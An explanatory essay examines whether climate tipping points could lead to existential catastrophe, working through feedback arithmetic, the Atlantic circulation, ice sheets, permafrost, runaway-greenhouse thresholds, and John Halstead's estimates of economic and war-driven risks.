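# Climate tipping points and the argument for existential risk

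## How the argument gets from a tipping point to the end of civilization

Climate tipping points are thresholds beyond which a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, a rainforest or an ocean current, keeps changing on its own even if the planet stops warming. The phrase came from sociological studies of racial segregation in American neighbourhoods and reached climate science through Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) and a 2005 lecture by the climate scientist James Hansen, according to *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025). The research literature on climate tipping points has since grown to more than 2,200 papers.

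Some campaigners and researchers argue that crossing these thresholds could bring down civilization or end the human species. John Halstead and David Thorstad, who both write on risks to humanity's long-term future, have examined that argument in detail. The full argument has more steps than the short version, and most of them lie outside climate science.

### The terms

A tipping element is a part of the climate system that can shift to a different state, and its tipping point is the threshold at which the shift becomes self-sustaining. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines a tipping point more loosely as a "critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly and/or irreversibly".

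An ice sheet shows how a tipping point works. Its surface can be two or three kilometres high, and air warms by roughly six degrees for each kilometre of descent. If summer melting outpaces snowfall, the surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster and makes it sink further. This is a positive feedback, a process in which a change causes more of the same change. Snowfall can replace the lost ice while the loss is small, but past a certain point it cannot, and the sheet keeps shrinking even after the climate stops warming. Cooling the planet to its earlier temperature may not restore the ice either. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023), Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, gives the example of West Antarctica, where the ice would not return to its present shape even if temperatures fell back to today's.

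When one element's change pushes others past their thresholds, the result is a tipping cascade.

The argument can end in either a global catastrophe or an existential one. A global catastrophe does severe harm worldwide, but humanity may still recover from it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse without recovery. Public debate often confuses the two. Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022), in *The existential risk space of climate change*, point out that the IPCC has used "existential" for the threat of rising seas to small island states, and that Joe Biden used it in 2021 for climate change as a whole. They would apply it to anything that threatens the survival or basic needs of a person, a community, a country or humanity. Climate change is an existential risk to some low-lying places in that sense,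 but this does not show whether it could cause human extinction.

Kemp also objects to the philosopher Toby Ord's stricter definition, under which an existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Kemp argues that what counts as potential depends on one's values. The objection is reasonable for futures in which people survive in a diminished condition, but extinction clearly meets the definition whatever one's values.

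### Amplification and runaway

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. Other things do change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and a warmer planet has less snow and sea ice to reflect sunlight. The feedback gain, f, is the extra warming that feedbacks add for each degree of warming. With f = 0.5, the first 1.2°C brings another 0.6°C, which brings 0.3°C, then 0.15°C, and so on. The additions shrink, and their sum is finite:

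total warming = initial warming × (1 + f + f² + f³ + …) = initial warming / (1 − f)

With f = 0.5, total warming is 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4°C, and with f = 0.6 it is 1.2 / 0.4 = 3.0°C. At f = 0.9 the total is 12°C, which is terrible but finite. The additions stop shrinking only when f reaches 1. Warming then becomes a runaway, which means it continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as a change in f.

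One can use the formula to work out the gain from the total warming. The IPCC's latest likely range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, as Kemp reports it, is 2.5 to 4°C, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.52 to 0.70. The very likely range of 2 to 5°C corresponds to a gain of about 0.40 to 0.76. All these gains are well short of 1. The same arithmetic explains why scientists find the upper end of the warming range hard to pin down, since raising f from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.4°C while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 2°C. These figures leave out slow responses such as the shrinking of ice sheets and the release of carbon from thawing ground, so the gain over many centuries is probably higher.

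An ice sheet can pass a point of no return even while the planet's gain stays below 1, because the sheet has its own feedback loop, measured in metres of height rather than degrees of warming. Once each metre of lost height causes at least another metre of loss, the sheet has a local gain of 1 or more, and it shrinks until it reaches a new balance or the ice is gone. This adds a limited amount of warming to the planet's loop, because there is only so much ice to lose. Suppose for simplicity that an element adds 0.1°C when it tips. The formula treats this as initial warming, so with f = 0.6 it grows to 0.25°C. Five such elements tipping in a cascade would add 1.25°C, which could do a great deal of damage without any planetary runaway.

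In climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check*, the climate scientist David McKay reserves "runaway" for warming that feeds on itself until the oceans evaporate, as probably happened on early Venus. He thinks human emissions probably can't start it, partly because each additional unit of carbon dioxide warms the planet less than the one before.

### The five steps

Written out, the argument from tipping points to existential catastrophe goes like this:

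1. Warming crosses the threshold of at least one tipping element.
2. The change then sustains itself, and people cannot halt it by halting the warming.
3. The change is large enough and fast enough to do severe harm across the world.
4. That harm brings down societies everywhere. It may do so directly, through heat, hunger and flooding, or indirectly, through war and political breakdown.
5. Humanity dies out, or the survivors never rebuild.

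Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones hold. The first can fail because warming may never reach the threshold. The threshold is very uncertain for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north. Kopp and colleagues cite a review that put it between 1.4°C and 8°C of warming, with low confidence.

Ice sheets respond slowly, so crossing a threshold temperature does not immediately complete the change. If the world passed 2°C for a few decades and people then removed enough carbon from the air to bring temperatures back down, McKay thinks the retreat might stop short of total collapse. The second step therefore depends on how long the warming lasts as well as how much the world warms.

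A self-sustaining change can still fail the third step if it is slow. Losing the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would raise sea level by about ten metres, but over centuries if not millennia, according to Huggel and colleagues. People can move cities in that time, but they could do much less about the same rise in a hundred years.

Severe harm does not always cause a society to collapse, either. The Mayan city-state of Caracol went through two similar droughts, and Kemp reports that it showed few signs of breakdown during one of them. The other coincided with a lasting crisis, at a time when war and inequality were already destabilising the city. Collapse can also be temporary. Kemp lists the Western Roman, Khmer and Assyrian empires among the states that climatic stress helped to break up, and people later built new states in all of those regions. That is some evidence against the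 fifth step, but it is weaker than it looks because those regions had functioning neighbours, and a worldwide collapse would leave none.

Since the conclusion requires all five steps, its probability is the product of five probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps hold. Someone who gives every step 90 per cent should give the conclusion 59 per cent, and someone who gives every step 50 per cent should give it about 3 per cent. This calculation is useful but easy to abuse, because a sceptic can lower the result just by splitting the argument into more steps and giving each a middling probability. The steps are also correlated, since a large cascade would make both the third and the fourth more likely. And the calculation covers only the route through tipping points. Kemp argues that climate change could be catastrophic at just 2°C under the wrong social conditions, which would not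 require any element to tip.

### Who has argued for which steps

Will Steffen and colleagues made the best-known case for the early steps in 2018, in "Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene", usually called the "Hothouse Earth" paper. They proposed that at around 2°C, one element might tip and add enough warming to tip the next, and that such a cascade could warm the planet to about 4°C even after people had stabilized their own emissions. In the formula's terms, the long-run gain would reach 1 somewhere above 2°C and fall back below 1 near 4°C, where the climate would settle.

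McKay, who was working on the research project behind that paper, stressed in a post on climatetippingpoints.info how little it had established. It was a perspective piece proposing a hypothesis, and its diagrams were illustrations, not results. It set 2°C as a precautionary boundary and described the location of any planetary threshold as uncertain. The drift to 4°C would take until about the year 3000. As of May 2020, when he last updated the post, McKay knew of no convincing proof that 2°C of lasting warming would set off this drift. Even if the hypothesis is right, it supports the first two steps much better than the third, because a change spread over a thousand years gives people a long time to respond.

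Timothy Lenton and colleagues went further in a 2019 commentary in *Nature*, arguing that the time left to prevent tipping might already have shrunk towards zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take thirty years at best. According to Huggel and colleagues, they also suggested that a global cascade involving ice sheets, the Amazon, Arctic sea ice and permafrost would threaten the existence of civilization. This is the fourth step of the argument, but Huggel and colleagues found that scientists had hardly analysed what such large shifts would do to human societies. They add that none of the "key risks" in the IPCC's fifth assessment reached a level that would threaten civilization.

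Kemp and colleagues wrote about that gap in "Climate Endgame" (2022). The paper set out a research agenda, though readers sometimes cite it as a forecast of collapse. It called for work on extreme states of the Earth system over the long term, mass death and illness, the fragility of societies, and assessments that combine climate change with other catastrophic threats. The case for this work is partly that researchers have neglected high levels of warming. In his later chapter, Kemp cites a survey in which more than 60 per cent of responding IPCC authors expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, and a text-mining study in which fewer than 10 per cent of the IPCC's mentions of temperature rise concerned warming that high.

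Kemp believes climate change could cause a global catastrophe, but he also writes that several peer-reviewed studies describe high warming as "existential" or "beyond catastrophic" and "never spell out" how its impacts would lead to mass mortality. This shortage of research doesn't show that the fourth step is false, but it does mean that nobody can yet estimate its probability with good grounds.

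### Whether "tipping point" names one kind of thing

Kopp and colleagues object to the concept of a tipping point, on which the argument rests. A tipping point in Gladwell's sense is both self-sustaining and abrupt, but climate scientists apply the label to processes that have one of these properties, or neither. The loss of an ice sheet is self-amplifying and irreversible, but not abrupt on a human timescale. Arctic summer sea ice, which appears in many lists of tipping elements, seems to shrink in proportion to warming and could grow back.

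In at least some climate models, the AMOC collapses in one run and survives in another with identical greenhouse gas emissions. If the real ocean behaves like that, the AMOC can tip, but there is no particular temperature at which it must. Better measurement would then not find a threshold, because the outcome depends on chance.

The underlying changes can still be harmful, and Kopp and colleagues call many of them important. Their criticism is that a reader who sees a dozen processes grouped under one name can easily combine the speed of one with the size of another, and infer a disaster that no single element would produce. They propose stating separately, for each element, whether its change is abrupt, whether it is irreversible and whether it amplifies itself. Defenders of the term can fairly answer that the IPCC's definition does not require all three, since it uses the words "often"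 and "and/or".

Another complaint, that talk of tipping points breeds fatalism, has less support. Kopp and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis to test. In one experiment they cite, people who read about tipping points and people who read about steady change did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought the climate was.

### The warming that current policies imply

The newest official estimate is in the Emissions Gap Report, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published on 21 October 2026. It projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fully deliver their latest pledges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*. An independent estimate a month later, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), projects 2.7°C under current policies, compared with 1.3°C of warming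 in 2024. Even the most ambitious path that UNEP still considers possible would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) explains.

Several tipping elements are at risk well below 2.8°C. In September 2026 UNEP warned in another report of a higher risk to the West Antarctic and Greenland ice sheets, the AMOC and the Amazon rainforest, according to Xinhua's *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown* (2026). The summary of the October report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), adds permafrost carbon and coral reefs, and states that the risk grows with every additional fraction of a degree and every additional year above 1.5°C. Climate Action Tracker regards 1.5°C combined with deforestation as already a threshold for widespread loss of the Amazon.

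The 2022 scientific review that gave the wide range for the AMOC covered sixteen elements. It found that six, including low-latitude coral reefs and both ice sheets, are likely to tip between 1.5 and 2°C of warming, and that the world may already have crossed the thresholds for five. So on current policies, the first step of the argument will probably hold for several elements at once.

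## What each tipping point could do

The harm from crossing a threshold depends on the tipping element. John Halstead reviewed the main ones in *Climate change & longtermism* (2022), which he wrote as research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill is a philosopher who defends longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to how the far future goes.

### Halstead's method and reviewers

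Halstead estimates emissions first, then the warming they would cause, then the damage. He argues that people could recover 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels, whereas some studies had assumed 5 or 10 trillion. Burning all 3 trillion would raise carbon dioxide to about 1,600 parts per million (ppm), compared with 415 ppm when he was writing. This would most likely cause 7°C of warming, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5°C.

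He thinks this is extremely unlikely. Under 2022 policies, he expected about 2.7°C of warming by 2100, with around a 5 per cent chance of 4°C. Projections from late 2026 are almost the same, at 2.7 and 2.8°C. That supports his central estimate, but he also expected climate policy to strengthen, and projected warming has not fallen in four years.

Nineteen named reviewers commented on drafts. They included the climate scientists Matthew Huber and Dan Lunt, Laura Jackson of the UK Met Office, and the permafrost researcher Christina Schädel. Several others worked for charities and research groups close to MacAskill's, and one came from the protest movement Extinction Rebellion. The process was looser than journal peer review because Halstead decided whether to publish. One of the climate scientists later wrote that he had checked his sections much as he would a journal article, but had not really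 reviewed the overall method.

### Low cloud

Halstead worries most about clouds. Sheets of low clouds cover large parts of the subtropical oceans and reflect sunlight. They last because their tops lose heat to the sky, which keeps the air below them churning and brings up moisture from the sea. More greenhouse gas overhead slows that heat loss. In a 2019 simulation by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, the clouds broke up once carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 ppm. The planet had already warmed by 5°C, and losing the clouds added another 8°C. This would be a runaway in the strict sense, but a short one, because it would end once the clouds were gone.

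The simulated change took about a month, but only because the model's ocean heated unrealistically fast. Halstead, who corresponded with Schneider, expects the real change would take years to decades. The threshold is also uncertain. Schneider's team found that it could be as high as 2,200 ppm if the sinking of air onto the clouds weakens as the world warms, which is more than all the recoverable fossil fuel could produce.

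Scientists disagree about whether the effect is real, and the geological record cannot easily settle the question. Carbon dioxide was last this high tens of millions of years ago, and the best temperature records from then have roughly one sample every 4,000 years, so they would not show a jump that took a century.

Halstead thinks hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die, and that civilization would survive in a greatly diminished form. But he puts the chance of reaching 1,200 ppm before 2100 at probably below 0.1 per cent. Current policies lead to about 550 ppm, and the highest standard emissions scenario leads to only about 900. The 2026 projections give no reason to raise his estimate.

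### The Atlantic circulation

The AMOC carries warm, salty water north. This water gives up its heat to the air, becomes denser, sinks, and flows back south at depth. Warming and fresh water both make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. The current then weakens and brings less salt north, which makes the surface water even lighter.

Halstead reports a 1 to 5 per cent modelled chance of collapse at 4°C of warming, and says the models probably understate it. He took the estimate from the IPCC, whose chart shows the chance rising to nearly 50 per cent at 8°C. The IPCC thought its models were too stable, partly because they left out meltwater from Greenland.

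Newer simulations look much worse. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, discuss model runs that extend to 2300. The deep circulation shut down in every model under the highest emissions, and in at least one model under each of the lower scenarios. Mixing of surface water into the deep ocean failed first, over 20 to 30 years, and the deep current then took 50 to 100 years to fade. A shallow circulation survived, but it carried no heat to the far north, so Europe's climate would change as much as if the whole system had stopped.

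Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks then ask whether the current collapses too easily in these models. Direct measurements show no significant decline in the real current so far. Some of the models also warm too much for a given amount of carbon dioxide and react too strongly when the air becomes cleaner. Either fault could make a model simulate a collapse that would not really happen, or simulate one too early. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks propose tests for such faults but do not claim that the models probably have them.

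The speed of warming may matter as much as the amount. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, raised carbon dioxide in one climate model at three different rates. At 2.5 ppm a year, close to today's 2.6, and at double that rate, the circulation began to collapse at 2.0°C of warming. At 0.5 ppm a year, it was still running at 5.5°C. Slow warming gives the deep ocean time to become lighter along with the surface, so water can keep sinking. Increased evaporation and retreating sea ice also help the surface lose heat.

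That result depends on a large correction. The model's circulation is unrealistically stable, so van Westen and colleagues added fresh water to the North Atlantic throughout the runs, at about 90 per cent of the amount that would make the circulation collapse by itself. With two-fifths as much added water, the circulation recovered under a medium emissions scenario in which it had collapsed with the full amount. The experiment is good evidence that speed matters, but much weaker evidence that 2°C is the danger point.

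*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop of 61 experts. They agreed that the AMOC will weaken, but disagreed about whether it has weakened already and whether it can tip under realistic emissions. They also agreed that the evidence for total collapses in the past is less robust than researchers once thought. That includes the evidence for a collapse during the Younger Dryas, a cold spell about 12,000 years ago that Halstead uses as his example of what a severe weakening does.

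*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a review that researchers produced with the help of AI, notes that models fine enough to resolve ocean eddies suggest the current is more stable, although it could still collapse in some of them. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026), a study of how to calculate the probability of collapse, describes it as "poorly constrained".

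Halstead's estimate of 1 to 5 per cent now looks too low, at least for the centuries after 2100. The risk would be that low only if the models shared a serious fault. But nobody has a well-supported number to replace it, and if the speed of warming matters as much as van Westen and colleagues found, a probability based only on reaching 4°C omits a major factor.

The effects would be severe and uneven. Halstead expects lands around the North Atlantic to cool by 1 to 2°C on balance, and the monsoons of India and West Africa to weaken. A weaker West African monsoon between the late 1960s and the 1980s contributed to a famine that killed tens of thousands of people. One study found that cropland in Britain would shrink from 32 to 7 per cent of the land area unless farmers irrigated. Irrigation would cost over £800 million a year, about 0.04 per cent of the economy (Halstead writes 0.3 per cent,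 apparently a slip). He concludes that rich countries could adapt and that world agriculture would remain viable, but he knew of no study of how a collapse would affect farming worldwide.

### West Antarctica

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground that is below sea level and slopes downwards inland. As warm seawater melts the edge of the ice, the edge retreats into deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster.

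In Halstead's bad case, the ice sheet's collapse raises the sea by around 5 metres over 100 years, almost seven times as fast as the most likely rise this century of about 75 centimetres. He associates the danger mainly with warming above 3°C. The 2022 review of sixteen tipping elements put the likely threshold at 1.5 to 2°C, and UNEP's September 2026 warning is consistent with that, so the ice sheet is more likely to pass its threshold than Halstead's account suggests. The chance of a collapse within a century does not increase as much, because the ice would probably take much longer to disappear.

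Even for the fast case, Halstead cites research suggesting that the Netherlands could keep its territory under 5 metres of sea-level rise for about €80 billion. Poorer coastal regions could not afford such defences. One of his reviewers, the adaptation researcher Jochen Hinkel, argued that if the sea had risen by 2 metres in 2100, it would keep rising quickly and eventually threaten places that had protected themselves until then. Halstead accepts this and expects massive suffering. But even melting all the ice on Earth, the upper bound, would raise the sea by about 80 metres and leave most land dry.

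### Permafrost and seabed methane

Permafrost is ground that stays frozen from year to year. When it thaws, microbes break down the plant remains in it and release carbon dioxide and methane. For each degree of global warming, the IPCC expects thawing permafrost to release 18 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100, with a range of 3.1 to 41 billion. The IPCC also estimates that 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon warm the planet by about 1.65°C. From these figures one can work out the gain:

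18 billion tonnes of carbon × 3.67 = 66 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide

18 / 1,000 × 1.65°C = 0.03°C of extra warming per degree

The top of the range gives 0.07°C. The 1.65°C figure already includes water vapour and the other fast feedbacks, so the permafrost gain applies directly to a warming projection. If a projection of 2.8°C omitted permafrost entirely, adding it would give 2.8 / (1 − 0.03), or about 2.9°C.

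Some permafrost thaws abruptly, when ice in the soil melts and the ground slumps. The IPCC estimates that abrupt thaw could contribute up to half of the total release. If the estimate of 18 billion tonnes excludes abrupt thaw entirely, including it would at most double the gain, to 0.06, or to 0.14 at the top of the range. Methane adds more warming per tonne than carbon dioxide but lasts only about ten years in the air. Halstead's estimate covers carbon dioxide and methane from permafrost and the seabed. Its 95th percentile is 0.2°C of added warming by 2100 on roughly the current path. The world would warm by about another 1.5°C over that period, so the gain at that percentile is about 0.13.

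Thawing continues after 2100, when these figures end. Under the highest emissions scenario, permafrost could release more than 600 billion tonnes of carbon between 2100 and 2300, enough for about another degree of warming. But that scenario involves burning 5 trillion tonnes of fossil carbon, more than Halstead thinks people could recover.

Methane hydrates, an icy mixture of water and methane beneath the seabed and permafrost, are the more dramatic worry. They hold 1.5 to 2 trillion tonnes of carbon. In 2013 Gail Whiteman and colleagues warned that 50 billion tonnes of methane could escape from the seabed off eastern Siberia, perhaps suddenly. Halstead calculates that this would warm the planet by about 2°C within ten years. He considers this very unlikely because bacteria in the sea consume most of the methane before it reaches the air, and because the Arctic was warmer than today around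 125,000 years ago without any sign of a massive release. The IPCC gives a 1 to 10 per cent chance that hydrates will "substantially" warm the climate over the next few centuries, but Halstead points out that it does not define "substantially".

The carbon feedbacks are small even when combined. The table in the "Hothouse Earth" paper adds up to 0.47°C of extra warming by 2100 if the world reaches 2°C, a gain of about 0.24°C per degree. Halstead correctly objects that the paper never explains where the rest of its projected warming would come from, but he gets one entry wrong. He converts 100 billion tonnes of carbon from a dying Amazon into 0.017°C, when his own conversion rate gives 0.17°C.

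### The runaway greenhouse

Some writers fear that these feedbacks could push the planet into a state that no one could survive. In a moist greenhouse, the air becomes so hot and wet that the oceans slowly escape to space. A runaway greenhouse, the probable fate of early Venus, would heat the surface to about 1,300°C.

Halstead compares the carbon dioxide levels at which models enter a runaway or moist greenhouse with the 1,600 ppm that burning all recoverable fossil fuel would produce. The lowest figure for a runaway greenhouse comes from a 2014 study by Ramses Ramirez and colleagues, whose model came close to one at 3,300 ppm under what they called the most alarmist assumptions possible. Other models enter a runaway greenhouse only at 10,000 ppm or far more. A simulation of a planet covered by an ocean 50 metres deep entered a moist greenhouse at 1,500 ppm, which Halstead adjusts to about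 4,400 ppm for the real Earth.

When Halstead posted the report's summary online, a reader challenged his definition of a moist greenhouse. Halstead had given the threshold as an average surface temperature of 67°C, compared with 15°C today. The reader said that 67°C is roughly where the climate would settle after the change, and that the point of no return could come much earlier, perhaps after 10°C of warming. The planet might then heat up within 4 to 40 years, the reader added. Halstead replied that someone else had also raised problems with the passage, and he agreed to revise it. He still thought that Toby Ord's estimate of extinction risk from climate change, 1 in 1,000 over the next century, was too high.

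The reader was right about the definition. People would die long before the oceans were gone, so the relevant threshold is the warming that starts the change. But this correction weakens Halstead's conclusion less than it might seem, because his main argument is about how much carbon dioxide people could produce, and in most of the models, starting the change still takes at least twice that amount.

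However, models of very hot, steamy atmospheres are poor. Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson, who reviewed the physics in 2012, thought a full runaway greenhouse very unlikely but could not completely rule out a jump to a much warmer climate. Halstead answers that models could also be wrong about the chance of a new ice age, so the two uncertainties may cancel out. This reply is weak because emissions warm the climate, which makes an ice age less likely.

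### The argument from the deep past

Halstead's better evidence is that the Earth has been much hotter before. In the mid-Cretaceous, roughly 100 million years ago, it was about 20°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. During the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, about 56 million years ago, it was 17°C warmer, with more than 2,000 ppm of carbon dioxide in the air. There were no ice caps, so any feedback from thawing ground or seabed methane could have taken effect, yet neither period led to a runaway greenhouse. Halstead adds that hot periods since the start of the Cretaceous have not caused ecological disaster either. Earlier ones did, which he attributes to the continents having formed a single landmass at the time.

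*Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* largely agrees with him but concedes that past warming is an imperfect guide because the world is warming faster now. It says the 5°C rise of the Thermal Maximum took 3,000 to 20,000 years, which is at most 0.17°C per century. Warming from 1.3°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2100 would be about 2°C per century, roughly twelve times as fast.

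How much the speed of warming matters depends on the tipping element. A runaway greenhouse depends mainly on how hot the planet gets and what its air contains, so a slow approach to 17°C is a fair test of it. But in simulations by van Westen and colleagues, the Atlantic circulation survived warming of about 0.4°C per century and collapsed at about 3°C per century. It could therefore collapse during the current warming even if it survived every earlier hot period in the record.

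Nobody farmed in those periods either. Small mammals lived through the Thermal Maximum, which is some evidence that a few humans could do the same but little evidence that billions of people could feed themselves. Halstead acknowledges this difference and relies on crop studies to address it. He also accepts that the planet may have been lucky, which is hard to dismiss because nobody would be here to study the record if an earlier hot period had ended in a runaway greenhouse. The Sun has also brightened by about 0.5 per cent since the Eocene, but he calculates that this adds only 0.6°C.

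### The direct risk of extinction

Halstead builds three rough models of how the physical effects of warming could kill everyone. Each multiplies the chance that emissions get high enough by the chance of extinction if they do.

| Route to extinction | Chance that emissions go far enough | Chance of extinction if they do | Direct risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moist or runaway greenhouse | 1 in 500,000 | 10% | 1 in 5 million |
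| Warming of about 10°C | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 million |
| Loss of low cloud | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 1 in 200,000 |

The 10 per cent comes from one researcher, and Halstead thinks it is too high. The second row also assumes that everyone would die at 10°C of warming, and the third that everyone would die after the loss of low cloud. Halstead expects people to survive both.

The figures in the emissions column are the weakest, because they come from his own back-of-the-envelope model of a world that never stops burning fossil fuels, and he found no published estimates to compare them with. Even if burning all the fuel were certain to cause a moist greenhouse, the risk in the first row would rise only to 1 in 500,000. Errors in the emissions figures could change the risk more. If the chance of passing 1,200 ppm were 0.1 per cent, the limit he gives for this century, the risk from cloud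 breakup would be 1 in 2,000, not far from Ord's estimate. Even that figure assumes that everyone would die if the clouds broke up.

The new evidence on the Atlantic circulation and West Antarctica hardly changes this table, because Halstead doesn't count either among the ways climate change could directly cause extinction. He struggles to get that risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time, excluding war and political breakdown, which he estimates separately.

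## Whether the damage could end civilization, and how likely that is

Civilization could collapse even if Earth remained habitable. Warming might impoverish countries until their governments fall, or help push nuclear powers into war. Critics have attacked Halstead's treatment of both dangers.

### The economic damage

One of the two main ways economists estimate climate damage is to add up the losses sector by sector. One study that Halstead relies on, by Jun'ya Takakura and colleagues (2019), covers river and coastal flooding, farming, undernourishment, deaths from heat, heating and cooling, workers' health and power generation. Models of this kind estimate that 4°C of warming would make world GDP around 5 per cent lower than it would be without climate change. Halstead expects average incomes to rise by several hundred per cent this century, so a 5 per cent loss would still leave the average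 person much richer than today.

Other economists compare a country's output in hot and cool years, then apply the result to future warming. Some of these statistical models give a loss of about 25 per cent at 4°C. Marshall Burke and colleagues (2015) projected a 23 per cent loss by 2100 under the highest emissions scenario, with a 5 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent. In 30 per cent of their simulations, climate change made the world richer.

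Halstead prefers the sector models. He points out that a hot year is different from a hotter climate. The average temperature in the United States jumped by 1°C between 1997 and 1998, whereas the climate warms by about 0.02°C a year, which gives people much longer to adapt. Burke's team found no sign that countries had become better at coping with heat since 1960. Halstead finds this hard to believe, because heat harms rich economies partly by slowing down workers, and richer people buy air conditioning. But he accepts that the difference between weather and climate can also make the statistical estimates too low, because a comparison of hot and cool years cannot capture sea level rise or a tipping point that no country has yet experienced.

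The economic damage also depends heavily on whether heat reduces output only in the year it strikes or slows growth permanently. If warming cut annual growth from 2 to 1.8 per cent for 75 years, the world would end up about 14 per cent poorer than it would have been otherwise, whereas a single loss of 0.2 per cent would hardly matter. Burke's data were not enough to determine which is right.

Newer work gives some support to Halstead's caution about statistical models. Maximilian Kotz and colleagues projected a 19 per cent loss of income by mid-century in *The economic commitment of climate change* (2024). They retracted the paper in December 2025, after critics showed that data from one country, Uzbekistan, had strongly affected the results. But the UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* treats high estimates as credible. It reports that damage estimates based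 on observed weather are far higher than earlier model projections, and that even these could be too low because of tipping points.

Halstead grants that the sector models omit tipping points and any effect of warming on technological progress. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Simon Dietz and colleagues, 2021) combines published models of eight tipping points to estimate their effect on the social cost of carbon, the monetary damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In the main estimate, tipping points raise that cost by about 25 per cent, with roughly a 10 per cent chance of more than doubling it.

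Steve Keen and colleagues objected that these results were incompatible with climate science. They calculated that, in Dietz's model, tipping points reduce consumption by only about 1 per cent at 3°C of warming and 1.4 per cent at 6°C. Dietz and colleagues replied that their work was still informative, but agreed that the estimate was probably a lower bound.

Their treatment of the Atlantic circulation (AMOC) shows one reason why. In their model, a slowdown of the AMOC slightly reduced the cost of carbon because it cooled countries that were otherwise warming. Felix Schaumann and Eduardo Alastrué de Asenjo found in 2025 that a weaker current also makes the ocean absorb less carbon, and that the cost of this could outweigh the benefit of the cooling. We can infer little from either result about a full collapse that dries out farmland and weakens monsoons. Tipping points add to the 5 per cent,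 but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### From failed harvests to war

Halstead thinks the most important indirect risk is war between major powers, since they have the most destructive weapons. In the route he finds most plausible, warming damages crops, which leads to civil conflict that draws in other states.

There is some evidence for each link. Researchers agree that climate has so far caused much less civil conflict than poverty and weak government have, but they disagree about how much it will cause in the future. Another paper by Burke and colleagues implies that 4°C of warming would roughly double the risk of civil conflict. Halstead thinks this estimate is probably too high by at least a factor of two, partly because most of the data come from Africa. Kristian Gleditsch and colleagues (2008) found that a civil war raises the chance of a military dispute between two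 countries by 50 to 80 per cent, though such a dispute may be no more than a threat. Idean Salehyan (2008) found that 100,000 refugees crossing a border added about one percentage point to a 1.2 per cent risk of a dispute between neighbours. But Halstead expects most people who flee floods and droughts to stay in their own country.

He sees little role for climate change in a war between the United States and either China or Russia, because disputes such as the one over Taiwan's status have almost nothing to do with the climate. He worries more about India and Pakistan, which are already hot, have nuclear weapons, and each have around 40 per cent of their workers in farming. Even there, he argues, economic growth should outweigh the damage from climate change. He compares Burke's statistical model with two sector models, by Takakura and colleagues and by Tom Kompas and colleagues (2018).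 The table shows their results for income per person in 2100 after 4°C of warming.

| Model | India, compared with no climate change | India, compared with today | Pakistan, compared with no climate change | Pakistan, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kompas | −15% | +1,466% | −9% | +2,175% |
| Takakura | −8% | +1,595% | −8% | +2,200% |
| Burke | −80% | +268% | −80% | +400% |

The table's reassuring columns depend on a very optimistic assumption about income growth. Its figures imply that, without climate change, incomes would grow about eighteenfold in India and twenty-five-fold in Pakistan. If India's grew only fourfold, an 80 per cent loss would leave Indians poorer than they are today.

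Halstead also argues that even a 40 per cent loss at 4°C would be a small factor, because 4°C has only a 5 per cent chance of happening, which makes the expected loss 2 per cent. This average is a poor way to judge the risk of war, because if severe losses cause wars, the danger lies in the 5 per cent chance of a 40 per cent loss.

His model of the whole chain assumes that all the risk comes from India's conflicts with Pakistan and China. In the pessimistic version, climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, and civil conflict accounts for 20 per cent of the risk of war between them:

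1/3 × 20% = 6.7% of the risk of an India–Pakistan war

Halstead then assumes that this rivalry accounts for 30 per cent of the existential risk that great-power war creates through engineered diseases. Climate change would therefore account for 2 per cent of that risk (6.7% × 30%). He puts the rivalry's share at 10 per cent of the risk from advanced AI and 20 per cent of the risk from other technologies. With these and other pessimistic assumptions, the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change leads to an existential catastrophe through war. His best guess is about 1 in 100,000.

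He warns that such numbers can create false precision, and that there is "essentially no literature" on many of the inputs. But the model still shows which assumptions matter. Even if climate change caused all the civil conflict in India and Pakistan, the risk it poses through their rivalry would only triple. A route to catastrophe that the model omits could change the estimate much more.

### What the model might miss

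When Halstead published the report, Gideon Futerman, a researcher on existential risk, criticized it by asking why war between great powers should be the main indirect danger, and why a collapse should have one main cause at all.

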